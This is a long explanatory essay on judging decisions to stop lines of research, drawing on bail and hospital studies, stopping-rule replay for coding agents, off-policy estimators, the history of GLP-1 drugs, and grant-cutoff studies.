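These comparisons provide no information about a line that every manager would drop. Bail decisions have the same limitation. In New Hampshire, for instance, someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so even a lenient judge's decisions may not help us learn what such defendants would do if released.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova propose relying on the experts in these cases. Their method first trains a model to predict the human decision, which is always recorded. When the model predicts that experts are very unlikely to make the choice that would reveal the outcome (below 5% in their experiments), the method treats the experts' prediction as the true outcome. The battery company would therefore record a line as a failure if practically any manager would have dropped it.

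De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only investigated referrals have a record of whether the child was later taken into care. The method made almost no difference to overall performance, probably because the workers' decisions to reject a call were seldom that predictable. It helped much more on partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed that data so that the confident rejections were correct.

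In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to records where only one expert sees each case. They estimate how much each expert's past decisions influence a prediction, and infer agreement only when the prediction is confident and doesn't depend on only one or a few experts. They acknowledge that experts can agree because they share a mistake or bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out.

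This is a serious weakness in research. Experts believed that multiplication needed at least about *n* log *n* steps. If they had turned down every proposal to beat that bound, this method would have recorded each proposal as a failure, and OpenAI's algorithm would have looked impossible until it appeared.

### Patients who might have woken

Doctors treating patients in a coma after cardiac arrest face the same problem with much higher stakes. If they expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken. Shen, Huang and colleagues studied 2,497 patients from one American hospital in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026). The outcome under continued treatment is unknown for 1,429 of them. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of these, and organ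 failure or another cardiac arrest intervened for the other 562.

Of the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. The recovery rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 29% to 86%, depending on how many of the others recovered.

In an earlier study, specialists read summaries of the 1,429 unknown cases and estimated each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Three to five specialists judged each case, choosing from seven categories that ranged from no chance to more likely than not. Most estimates were 1% or lower.

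Shen and colleagues tested prediction models separately on the two groups. They compared predictions with actual outcomes where these were known and with the specialists' average estimate for the other patients, but didn't treat the specialists' estimates as true outcomes.

| How the model was trained | Ranking of known cases (AUROC, higher is better) | Error on known cases (Brier score, lower is better) | Average distance from specialists on unknown cases |
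|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate pull toward specialists | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong pull toward specialists | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who recovered above one who didn't, and the three models score almost the same on it. Yet the first model's predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown differed from the specialists' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, mostly because the predictions were much higher. That model was trained on a group in which 68% recovered.

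The third model was close to the specialists, but only because it gave nearly everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients who had recovered. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result. Giving every known case a 68% chance would score 0.218. On known cases, the third model did far worse than that and the second did slightly worse.

Some conflict between the two tests is probably unavoidable. The models used nine kinds of information, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. Two patients can look the same on all nine even though the doctors saw something at one patient's bedside that made them give up hope. A model would give both patients the same prediction, which can't match both the recovery of one and the specialists' pessimism about the other.

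Shen and colleagues stress that the specialists may also be wrong. Doctors who withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient never see such patients recover, so their pessimism can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Specialists trained in the same profession may share that pessimism.

A laboratory could copy the procedure by asking three outside researchers to read the file on each dropped line and estimate its chances of success. This would cost far less than continuing the work, and could identify a manager whose decisions to stop look unreasonable to other people. It would be least reliable for an approach that the whole field had dismissed.

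### How research differs from bail

American judges make millions of bail decisions a year, while a research manager may decide whether to continue a line of research only a few dozen times in a career. Even a hundred lines per manager is too few for a reliable comparison. In the example, the patient manager's success rate was 4 percentage points higher, but the standard error of that difference is 5.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 1,700 lines per manager to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size with the usual 5% two-sided test.

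A large funder could pool lines of research from many fields, but a record that can describe both a battery coating and a proof in number theory will contain little more than budgets and dates. Nearly everything that determines success would then be in *U*.

Laboratories also don't assign lines to managers at random. A manager may choose which lines to run, or be given the difficult ones because of a good reputation. Even with random assignment, a problem would remain. A bail judge's part is largely over after the decision, but a research manager goes on to give advice, hire people and buy equipment. If a more patient manager is also better at these things, more of that manager's lines will succeed for reasons unrelated to patience, and the manager is no longer a valid instrument. A company could avoid this by having one person decide which lines continue and someone else run them.

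Bail cases end within a reasonable time. The hotline study waited 730 days for each outcome, and the hospital study ended when patients were discharged or died. A line of research may take decades to succeed, as Prout's idea about atomic weights did, so some outcomes are missing even for lines that continue. If 10 of the strict manager's 30 failures are unfinished work, the range for continuing everything widens from 20–70% to 20–80%. Counting unfinished lines as failures would penalise managers who support slow work.

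Continuing a line of research is also less clearly defined than releasing a defendant, which a judge either does or doesn't do, though there may be conditions. A line might succeed with three more years of work but not with three more months, so *Y*(1) has no definite value until someone specifies how much more work counts as continuing.

People can also disagree about what counts as success. In the hotline study, a child's removal from home was used as a proxy for danger to the child, but De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues found that call workers were responding to serious risks that this measure missed. Kleinberg and colleagues note that judges may care about violent crime in particular, or about racial inequity. If a company counts publications as successes, a manager who stops a publishable line because it won't improve batteries will seem to have made a mistake.

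The methods also assume that each case's outcome is independent of decisions about the others. In a laboratory, a chemist who leaves one line may rescue another, and a result from one line may solve a problem in another. So the benefit of continuing all 100 lines isn't the sum of the benefits of continuing each one, especially if the company doesn't have enough chemists. When a line continues, there is also an outcome nobody sees, which is what the team would have achieved on other work.

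The methods suit AI research agents better. A developer can give the same task to hundreds of copies, assign them at random to versions that differ only in how readily they stop, and fix the deadline and the test of success in advance. The logs contain nearly everything an agent saw before it decided, so little is left in *U*. Overlap can still fail. If every copy drops an idea after the same weak test, the logs contain no outcome for that idea unless the developer makes some copies continue.

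## Estimating how a different stopping rule would have done

To test a stricter stopping rule on past records, an evaluator reads each record only up to the point where that rule would have stopped the line. If the battery company had let 100 lines like those in the worked example run for up to seven months, the evaluator could tell from its records that stopping after four failures would have left the company about 60 better off. But if the company had stopped every line after four failures, the evaluator couldn't tell from the records what three more months would have brought.

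### Replaying a stricter rule

In *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains*, Goel, Dann and Brunskill (2017) proposed letting some processes run to the end, then using the complete records to compare any number of stopping rules. They tested this on deciding when to buy an airline ticket, using about 1,000 price histories to compare 500 randomly chosen rules. On later flights from New York to Minneapolis, tickets cost $351 on average under the best of the more flexible rules, compared with $380 when bought at once and $307 for a buyer who knew the lowest price in advance.

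*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to coding agents, which try to fix a reported fault in a software project by searching the code, editing it and running tests. The agent's changes to the code are called a patch. A run consists of commands 1 to *T*. A stopping rule ends the run after some command τ and submits the patch as it stood then, or an earlier version.

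Their truncation result gives the conditions under which replay is exact. The rule must depend only on what the agent has seen so far. The record must preserve everything that the rule and the scorer use. The rule must also change nothing about the agent or its surroundings before it ends the run. The patch and the cost calculated from the old run then have the same probability distribution as if the rule had run live, because the agent receives the same inputs up to command τ with or without the rule and so behaves the same way.

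Because of the last condition, replay can't evaluate a new prompt, a question put to the agent halfway through, or an agent trained to stop sooner, since each changes what happens before the stop. Human teams raise the same problem. Researchers who know they will lose their funding after four failed months will probably plan those months differently from researchers who have seven, so the battery company's calculation is only approximate.

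The record can also be faulty. Yang and colleagues re-executed recorded commands, or used snapshots taken during the run, and reproduced the recorded final patch in 4,009 of 4,012 runs. They point out that a matching final patch doesn't prove that every intermediate patch was right.

### What stopping early cost the coding agents

When a rule submits the current patch, the change in the share of tasks solved is

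$$\Delta Q = -r \cdot u \cdot \delta$$

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, and *u* is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would have gone on to change its patch. δ is the net repair per change, meaning the share of those changes that turn a wrong patch into a right one minus the share that do the reverse.

One rule stops an agent once its own tests have passed twice on the same patch. When the open model Qwen3.6-27B ran in the program SWE-agent, the rule stopped 88% of runs. The agent would have changed its patch in 40% of those, with a net repair (the share of changes that fix a patch minus the share that break one) of 0.08. Multiplying the three gives a loss of 2.8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. In a simpler program, mini-SWE-agent, the same model would have changed its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs, and the loss was 0.3 points. Another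 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a negative net repair because its later changes broke more patches than they fixed, so stopping it early raised the share of tasks solved by 0.9 points.

The formula is simpler when stopping means abandoning a line that has produced nothing. The loss is then the share of lines stopped multiplied by the share of stopped lines that would have succeeded. For the battery company, that is 76% times 10.5%, or 8 successes lost per hundred lines.

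Yang and colleagues scored about 6,000 runs by eight open models. In a preregistered replication on 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule cut the cost of running the model by 22.8% and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point. They had decided beforehand to call the rule non-inferior only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 2 points. The saving is well supported, but the interval included losses larger than that, so the replication did not establish that the rule does no real harm.

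An earlier analysis of the same runs had passed that test, with an estimated loss of zero. But it had overlooked "staged" edits, which an agent has marked for inclusion in the next saved version, so some finished patches looked empty, and correcting their scores changed the result from a pass to a fail.

Replay needs little data because it compares the rule and the full run on the same attempts, so most of the luck cancels out. Yang and colleagues needed 56 tasks to detect a 2-point change with 80% power using replay. Comparing separate runs would have taken 1,184 tasks, more than the benchmark contains.

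The twice-passed rule mostly stops agents that have probably finished and does little about agents that are making no progress. A perfect stopping rule with access to the right answers could have saved 75% of the cost for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent. Ending successful runs as soon as the patch was correct accounts for 39 of those 75 percentage points, and abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded accounts for the other 36. No tested rule came close to that 36-point saving. A crude rule that abandons any run once it is longer than three-quarters of past runs saved 13–21% of the cost but lowered scores by 8–16 points, based on scores from before the correction.

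### Why code is easier to score than research

Yang and colleagues could score a patch at any stage because each task in their benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, comes with tests that the agent never sees. Running the tests takes little time, needs no expert and doesn't disturb the agent.

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) uses the same kind of tests to measure how long agents keep working after solving a task. In successful runs by two open models, a median of 35–60% of steps came after the first correct patch, depending on the model and benchmark. For the commercial models Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the medians were 54% and 36%. Across the settings where the paper tracked correct patches, agents later broke 1–8% of them and submitted a wrong one. However, agents spent most of the extra steps checking and exploring, and an agent that can't see the hidden tests has good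 reason to check.

A battery team in its fourth month can only learn whether its coating idea is sound by running the experiments that the stopping rule would cancel, because there is no hidden test to check the idea against. A research result may also need expert graders, as in the shadow evaluations, and the graders may disagree about how valuable it is.

A team's own tests are not a good substitute. In Yang and colleagues' runs, when the agent stopped because its own tests had passed, the patch failed the hidden tests about 30% of the time. Replay on research records is therefore most trustworthy for lines that ran long enough to clearly succeed or fail.

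### Predicting the result before the end

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes benchmarks cheaper by using recorded runs to learn when an agent's result has become predictable. It trains one predictor of success and one of failure on more than 21,000 runs by other agents. When either predictor's confidence is high enough, the system halts the run and records the prediction as the score.

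Across three benchmarks, this saved 13–26% of steps, and the predictions were right 89–97% of the time. Agents' measured success rates shifted by about one or two points on average. A lower confidence threshold saves more steps but distorts the success rates more. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 raised the saving from 26% to 63% of steps and the average shift from 1.1 to 4.1 points.

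The failure predictor is close to a rule for abandoning work. At the 0.95 threshold, it halted 14.4% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, and 3.3% of those would have succeeded. Abandoning the halted runs would have lost about one success in every 200 runs and saved 15% of the steps. That is a good trade-off for most users, but the predictor had learned from other agents' attempts at the same tasks, and a researcher with a new question has no such attempts to learn from. The predictions were also less useful for agents running in unfamiliar software.

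Such a predictor may identify which tasks are hard without identifying which attempts are going badly. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continue or Restart?* on 147,002 recorded runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of work, their predictors did no better than chance at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

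Recognising that a task is hard may be enough for deciding whether to abandon a whole line, since a hopeless task should be abandoned. But in that case the agent could have turned the task down at the start. In the main set of runs, seeing the early work raised the chance of ranking a success above a failure, across all tasks, only from 57% to 61%.

When a task has been attempted several times, replay can also evaluate a rule that stops one attempt and starts afresh, using another recorded attempt as the new one. Srinivasan and colleagues compared such rules with continuing, under a shared token limit. Continuing solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of 224 comparisons. A restart discards what the agent has learned about the code and leaves fewer tokens for the second attempt.

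Whether a restart helps depends heavily on how good the second attempt is likely to be. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that restarting the runs flagged by a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35. If half of 100 runs would succeed, such a monitor might flag 45 of the failures and 5 of the successes. Restarting all 50 loses 5 successes if none of the new attempts works. If 80% of them work, it gains 40 successes and loses 5. Evaluating a stopping rule therefore requires an estimate of how often the new attempts would succeed, as well as the rule's accuracy.

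### Rules that would have continued for longer

To estimate from old records how a rule that persists longer would have done, an evaluator needs lines of research that someone continued in circumstances where others stopped. Off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one decision rule to estimate how another would do, reweights the continued lines to represent those that were stopped.

In this example, each line of research is recorded as promising if it gave an encouraging early result and plain if it didn't. The company continued most of the promising lines and few of the plain ones.

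| | Promising | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 100 | 100 |
| Continued | 80 | 20 |
| Succeeded | 24 | 2 |

Of the 100 lines that continued, 26 succeeded. This 26% overestimates the success rate of a rule that continues everything, because promising lines are overrepresented among those that continued. To correct for this, each plain line that continued counts as five lines, and each promising one as 1.25. The weighted number of successes is 24 × 1.25 + 2 × 5 = 40 out of 200, or 20%.

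This is inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity, *e*(*X*), is the probability that a line with record *X* continued. As before, *D* is 1 for a line that continued and 0 for one that stopped, and *Y* is 1 for a success. With *n* lines, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D_i\,Y_i}{e(X_i)}$$

It works because, among lines with the same record, a share *e*(*X*) continues, and dividing by *e*(*X*) cancels that out:

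$$E\left[\frac{D\,Y}{e(X)}\,\middle|\,X\right] = \frac{e(X)\,P(Y(1)=1\mid X)}{e(X)} = P(Y(1)=1\mid X)$$

The first step requires that lines of research with the same record be equally promising whether researchers continued or stopped them. It also requires *e*(*X*) to be above zero (the overlap condition).

If the evaluator also has a model that predicts each line's chance of success, *m*(*X*), the doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors on the lines that continued:

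$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(X_i) + \frac{D_i}{e(X_i)}\big(Y_i - m(X_i)\big)\right]$$

A doubly robust estimate is right, apart from chance, if either the propensities or the predictions are right. Suppose the model wrongly gives every line a 26% chance of success, which predicts 52 successes. The promising lines that continued had 3.2 more successes than predicted, and the plain ones that continued had 3.2 fewer. With the correct weights, these errors become corrections of +4 and −16, which bring the estimate down from 52 to the correct 40. If the evaluator has the right model but wrongly thinks that every line had a 50% chance of continuing, the errors are zero, so the weights don't matter and the estimate is again 40. With both mistakes, the estimate stays at 52.

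Neither method can make up for missing overlap. If the company had stopped all 100 plain lines, the weighted estimate would count no successes among them and give 15% overall. A model trained on the promising lines might predict that 30% of the plain ones would succeed too, and the doubly robust estimate would then be 30%. The true rate would still be 20%, but the records would contain no evidence about plain lines against which to check either estimate.

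Thin overlap is nearly as bad. If the company continued one plain line in a hundred instead of one in five, the estimate would use that line to represent all hundred, and a lucky success would make all of them look viable. The standard error of the weighted estimate would rise from 4.4 points to 16.

### A decision every month

A team that reviews its work monthly can stop a line at any review, so the chance that the line survives is the product of its chances of passing each one. If a line has an 80% chance of passing each review, it has an 11% chance of passing ten, and each survivor represents about nine lines. If the chance is 50% per review, each line that survives ten reviews represents 1,024.

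Nie, Brunskill and Wager (2020), in *Learning When-to-Treat Policies*, study this problem in medicine, where a doctor may watch a patient for some time before starting a treatment with serious side effects. Their method also covers decisions about when to stop. It estimates the difference in outcome between acting now and acting one period later, then adds up those differences to compare whole rules. This uses the data better than ordinary weighting, which wastes most of the data because it uses only the records that match the proposed rule at every step. The method still requires overlap and a record of everything that affected both the decisions and the outcome.

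The second requirement is hard to meet when there are many decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) shows that a small influence from unrecorded information at each decision can produce an error that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. For instance, if a manager's hunches made viable lines 10% more likely to pass each review than the record suggests, the estimated success rate after ten reviews would be 2.6 times too high. The paper's method can still give useful bounds when hidden information affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient arrives at hospital, but research managers use their hunches at every review.

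Some dropped lines could also be treated as censored records, like those of patients who leave a study while still alive. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) describes a method that gives extra weight to the records that remain, according to how likely a record was to last that long. The method assumes that, given the record, the time of stopping is unrelated to the time at which success would have come, so it could suit lines that ended because a building flooded or a grant programme closed, but not lines that ended because they looked bad.

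### Continuing some dropped lines at random

A company can create overlap deliberately. Each time it decides to drop a line, it can use a random draw to give the team a one-in-ten chance of having to continue for up to ten more months. The draw doesn't depend on the manager's hunches, so the continued lines are a fair sample of all the lines the company decided to drop.

In the worked example, a line has a 0.2145 chance of being viable after four failures. The chance that it succeeds within ten more months is

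$$0.2145 \times (1 - 0.8^{10}) = 0.1915$$

or about 19%. To estimate that rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the company needs

$$n = \frac{0.1915 \times 0.8085}{0.03^2} \approx 172$$

continued lines, and therefore 1,720 dropped ones. Continuing half of the dropped lines instead of a tenth would bring the number of dropped lines down to 344, but the company would still have to pay for 172 continuations.

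Evaluators can also use these continuations to replay other stopping rules. A line that ran for ten extra months shows what would have happened under any rule that stopped it sooner, so one experiment can compare every stopping point from the fifth month to the fourteenth.

Some questions need far fewer lines than others. The table shows how many lines four of them need. For the last two, the company wants an 80% chance of reaching the right answer with the usual 5% significance test.

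| Question about the dropped lines | Lines to continue | Months of work |
|---|---|---|
| How many would succeed within ten more months, to a standard error of 3 points? | 172 | 1,516 |
| How many would succeed within three more months, to the same precision? | 104 | 300 |
| Would working up to ten more months on every line pay? | 46 | 405 |
| Would one more month on every line pay? | 7,100 | 7,100 |

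Ten more months would pay only if about 38% of the lines succeeded. The true figure is 19%, so a small experiment can show that the extra months wouldn't pay. One more month would pay if 5% succeeded, and the true figure is 4.3%. The company would need thousands of lines to detect that difference, but it would lose very little by choosing wrongly.

Human teams could distort the result. People told to continue a line they had given up may not try very hard, which would make dropped lines look worse than they are. And a manager who knows that one in ten dropped lines will be continued anyway may drop lines more readily.

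### Who can afford it

At the battery team's $50,000 a month, 1,516 months of work would cost about $76 million. The successes would recover some of this, but the experiment would still use up a third of the profit from all the lines the company had started. A company that drops 20 lines a year would also need 86 years to drop 1,720. Most laboratories therefore can't run this experiment. A large funder might be able to run the smaller one with 46 lines, which would cost about $20 million.

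Continuing an AI agent's run can cost very little. Shi and colleagues report that in mid-2026 one pass of a leading model through all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935, or less than $2 a task. At that rate, even 172 full-length runs would cost under $350. Open-ended research is more expensive. At the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent, 172 continuations would cost about $516,000, excluding processors and expert grading.

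Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did something similar on a large scale with failed runs by coding agents. They rebuilt the state of the software at many points in each run and let the agent resume from each point several times. The share of resumed runs that succeeded estimates the chance of success from that point, which is what someone deciding whether to stop needs to know. They made 15,576 continuations of 47 failed runs, an average of 331 per run. Researchers could not do this with a chemistry project, because they could not return it to the same point hundreds of times.

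Even in software, the rebuilt state matched the original in only 70 of 94 runs, mostly because programs printed values that changed each time. The 47 runs also came from tasks that the agent sometimes solved, so they provide little evidence about tasks that it never solves.

The experiment also tested a much less demanding method, reading the log, by having four leading models mark the first mistake in each failed run. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's measured chance of success hadn't fallen. Restarting where the chance had dropped sharply raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the marked step lowered it slightly.

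## Evidence of what dropped lines would have yielded

Most laboratories can't afford to continue randomly chosen dropped lines, but sometimes another group takes up a dropped line and shows part of what it would have yielded. In 1991, for example, Pfizer gave up on GLP-1, a gut hormone that makes the body release more insulin. Drugs that imitate GLP-1, such as Ozempic, now treat diabetes and obesity, and about one in eight American adults takes one.

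### The hormone that Pfizer dropped

Bylund's *Ozempic Sat Unused for Decades* retells the account of Jeffrey Flier of Harvard, who belonged to a startup that worked on GLP-1 with Pfizer's money. Trials in people had shown the hormone lowered blood sugar and slowed stomach emptying. Flier recalls that Pfizer then gave the team a year to find a way to deliver it through the nose, skin or mouth. The team failed, as it had expected to, and Pfizer ended the agreement. Pfizer's senior managers had concluded that insulin would always be the only injectable treatment for diabetes but, according to Flier, never explained why.

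The Danish company Novo Nordisk acquired the licence in 1992 and later developed semaglutide, sold as Ozempic. The managers' forecast was proved wrong in April 2005, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved exenatide, an injected diabetes drug that acts on the same receptor as GLP-1.

Pfizer's stated reason was therefore wrong, but it's less clear that the decision was. Researchers learned a great deal about GLP-1 soon after Pfizer left, as the history in *GLP-1 based therapy of obesity and type 2 diabetes* shows:

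| Year | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The receptor for GLP-1, and a substance from a lizard, the Gila monster, that activates it |
| 1993 | That infusing GLP-1 brings blood sugar to normal in people with type 2 diabetes |
| 1995 | The enzyme that destroys GLP-1 in the blood within about two minutes |
| 1998 | That GLP-1 reduces appetite and food intake in people |
| 2002 | That six weeks of infusion improves blood sugar and body weight |

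Pfizer had seen encouraging blood sugar results in its own trials, but it had little of what else a usable drug required. Natural GLP-1 disappears so quickly that patients needed a continuous infusion. *The discovery and development of GLP-1 based drugs* describes how a Novo Nordisk group, led by Lotte Knudsen from 1995, set out to engineer a longer-lasting version. Exenatide came from a lizard substance that survives in the blood for two to four hours. *For Weight Loss* reports that nausea and vomiting still nearly ended early trials of such drugs before researchers learned to raise the dose gradually.

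If Pfizer had continued, it might have made some of these discoveries sooner, or it might have spent years on a form of the hormone that could never become a practical drug. Bylund calls the delay caused by Pfizer's stopping certain in one sentence and likely in another, but the evidence supports only "likely". The reward was also years away. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1 billion in 2005 was worth about $260 million in 1991, before subtracting costs or allowing for the risk of failure.

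Eli Lilly passed up a related opportunity. ConscienHealth's *The Patent for GLP-1 in Obesity That No One Cared About* (2025) describes a lecture by Richard DiMarchi, who in 1996 was one of the Lilly scientists seeking a patent on treating obesity with a GLP-1 drug. By DiMarchi's account, Lilly did nothing with the patent because it didn't consider obesity a disease. If this was a mistake, Lilly misjudged the value of success rather than its likelihood, so a reviewer who checked only the laboratory evidence would have missed it. Lilly did join the development of exenatide, a GLP-1 drug for diabetes, in 2002.

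Both stories come from scientists whose work the companies turned down. The managers may have had reasons that Flier and DiMarchi never heard.

### Why revivals don't give an error rate

Such cases don't show that companies usually give up too soon, because people are more likely to remember the revivals that worked. Suppose drug companies drop 1,000 candidates and other companies later revive 100 of them, of which 10 succeed. People still tell the stories of the 10 successes and perhaps 2 of the failures. Someone counting those stories would conclude that 83% of dropped candidates would succeed if revived, although only 10% of the revivals did. The share of all 1,000 candidates that would have succeeded could be anywhere from 1% to 91%, because nobody tried the other 900.

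Even the 10% isn't the rate at which companies were wrong to drop a candidate, because companies tend to revive one when something has changed, such as a new way to make it last in the blood or a larger market. The second company is then testing a better prospect than the first one dropped. It may also have more money or more suitable skills. Novo Nordisk already specialised in insulin, which patients inject, so it had less reason than Pfizer to see injections as an obstacle.

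An evaluator can do better by starting from a list of dropped lines instead of a list of successes. The restarted drug trials in the Chinese study would be a fairer sample than Ozempic, since they are included whether or not they succeeded. For each success, the evaluator can then ask which of the things it depended on were available when the first team stopped. The sample would still leave out lines that nobody revived.

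### Grants just above and below the line

Funding agencies' limited budgets allow a fairer comparison. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, reviewers score each application, and the agency mostly funds the best-scored ones down to a cut-off. A method called regression discontinuity compares applicants who fall just on either side of it. Their applications should be about equally good, so if their later results differ sharply, the funding decision is probably the cause.

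Let *s* be an application's score, with higher scores better, and *c* the cut-off. *Y* is the later outcome, and *F* is 1 if the agency funds the application and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of funding at the cut-off is

$$\frac{\lim_{s\downarrow c}E[Y\mid s]-\lim_{s\uparrow c}E[Y\mid s]}{\lim_{s\downarrow c}P(F=1\mid s)-\lim_{s\uparrow c}P(F=1\mid s)}$$

The numerator is the jump in outcomes at the cut-off, and the denominator is the jump in the chance of funding. The denominator would be 1 if the agency followed the scores exactly, but agencies sometimes skip an application above the cut-off or fund one below it. The calculation is the same as for the strict and patient managers, with the cut-off replacing the choice of manager. It assumes that applicants can't push their scores just over the cut-off, and that nothing else about them changes abruptly there.

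Small differences in score seem to predict little about a grant's productivity. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that an application's ranking accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity among funded grants. That study also has the selective labels problem, since it can't show what the unfunded projects would have produced.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used the method on research grants and found that winning one led to only about one more publication over the next five years. They thought this understated the value of the money, largely because rejected applicants may have found funding elsewhere.

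Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for a major NIH grant, which averaged $1.3 million over five years. The study compared 561 applicants who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly missed. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics measured before the decision.

Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points over ten years. The scientists who remained published about as many papers as the winners, but in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

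The departure of weaker scientists from the near-miss group probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with many papers but few highly cited ones, until the same share of each group remained, and the near-miss group was still ahead. The size of the effect is less certain. The study's simplest comparisons count each paper separately, although one scientist writes many of them, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Its regression discontinuity estimate was only just significant (*p* = 0.041).

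The result also doesn't mean that rejection increased the total amount of good research, since that depends on how many applicants stay. Suppose everyone who stays publishes 20 papers. At the rates above, if 90 of 100 winners and 78 of 100 near-miss applicants stay, the winners produce 239 highly cited papers and the near-miss group produces 251. If only 60 and 48 stay, the winners produce 160 and the near-miss group 155.

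### Losing a grant and dropping a line

These studies are about people who didn't win a grant, many of whom may have continued the same work. According to *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, young researchers who don't win an NIH fellowship usually join a mentor's grant, apply to foundations, resubmit the application, or leave academic research. Only leaving is likely to end the line of research, and even then a colleague may take it over. Researchers who do win can also drop the proposed idea in the first year and spend the rest of the grant on another.

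Confusing rejection with abandonment can greatly understate how many abandoned lines would have succeeded. Suppose that 95% of lines just above the funding cut-off continue, and 70% of those just below it continue with other money. Suppose also that 15% of the lines above eventually succeed, compared with 12% of those below. An evaluator who counted every rejection as an abandonment would conclude that only 3% of abandoned lines would have succeeded. But the rejections ended only 25 lines in every 100 (95 minus 70). If the grant helped only by keeping those lines going, 3 of the 25, or 12%, would have succeeded. That figure would be too high if the money also helped lines that would have continued anyway, as it probably would.

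Neither Jacob and Lefgren nor Wang and colleagues measured whether applicants continued the line they had proposed, so nobody can make this correction to their results. However, Wang and colleagues found that changes of research direction didn't explain the near-miss group's later success. They also considered whether winning had tied people to their original ideas. If so, the winners' papers should have improved after the five-year grant ended, but they didn't improve significantly.

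A funder could adapt the method to stopping decisions by scoring lines at renewal, applying a cut-off, and recording which lines survived and what their authors published. The results would apply only to lines near the cut-off and would provide almost no evidence about an idea that every reviewer scored near the bottom. But the lines near the cut-off matter most for deciding whether to move it, because they are the ones a slightly more patient funder would keep.

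### Three papers with the findings withheld

If evaluators already know what a line of research can yield, they can judge a decision to drop it without waiting for someone to revive it. Du and Chung set up such a test in a software environment called Station. They chose three papers that had earned oral presentations at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave AI agents each paper's main question and experimental materials without its findings. The questions were whether an agent trained to play a box-pushing game makes internal plans, whether a language model's outputs have a simple structure, and how recurrent neural networks, which process information step by step, keep track of time.

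Each run began with six agents, three on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. It lasted 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent received an update and responded once. The agents had no internet access, but they could run experiments, write to each other and publish papers that the others could read. One of them became the supervisor and was instructed to keep the others on their chosen directions for at least 60 ticks, even after bugs or negative results.

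Every 50 ticks, each agent also had to review its work in the role of an outside expert. GPT-5.5 wrote all of these reviews, whichever model the agent normally used, and the prompts forbade sweeping claims that something was impossible.

Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings. An AI grader then counted a finding as recovered only if the agents' final report stated it and gave evidence for it. One of the planning paper's authors graded six reports without seeing the AI's marks, and agreed with them on 64 of 66 judgements.

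| Question | Findings recovered by tick 100 | Findings recovered by tick 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing agent | 72.4% | 75.8% |
| Structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Time in recurrent networks | 40.7% | 41.9% |
| Average | 61.2% | 62.7% |

Two other automated research systems, given at least as much experiment time, averaged between 14.4% and 20.6%. They differed from Station in many ways, so these results do not show that commitment caused the gap.

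The last 200 ticks added only 1.5 percentage points, well within the variation between runs, while the amount of text the agents produced more than doubled. If recovering these findings were the only goal, the agents should have stopped at tick 100. There is some evidence that the remaining time didn't produce other valuable discoveries either. An author of the planning paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

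### Was it persistence that helped?

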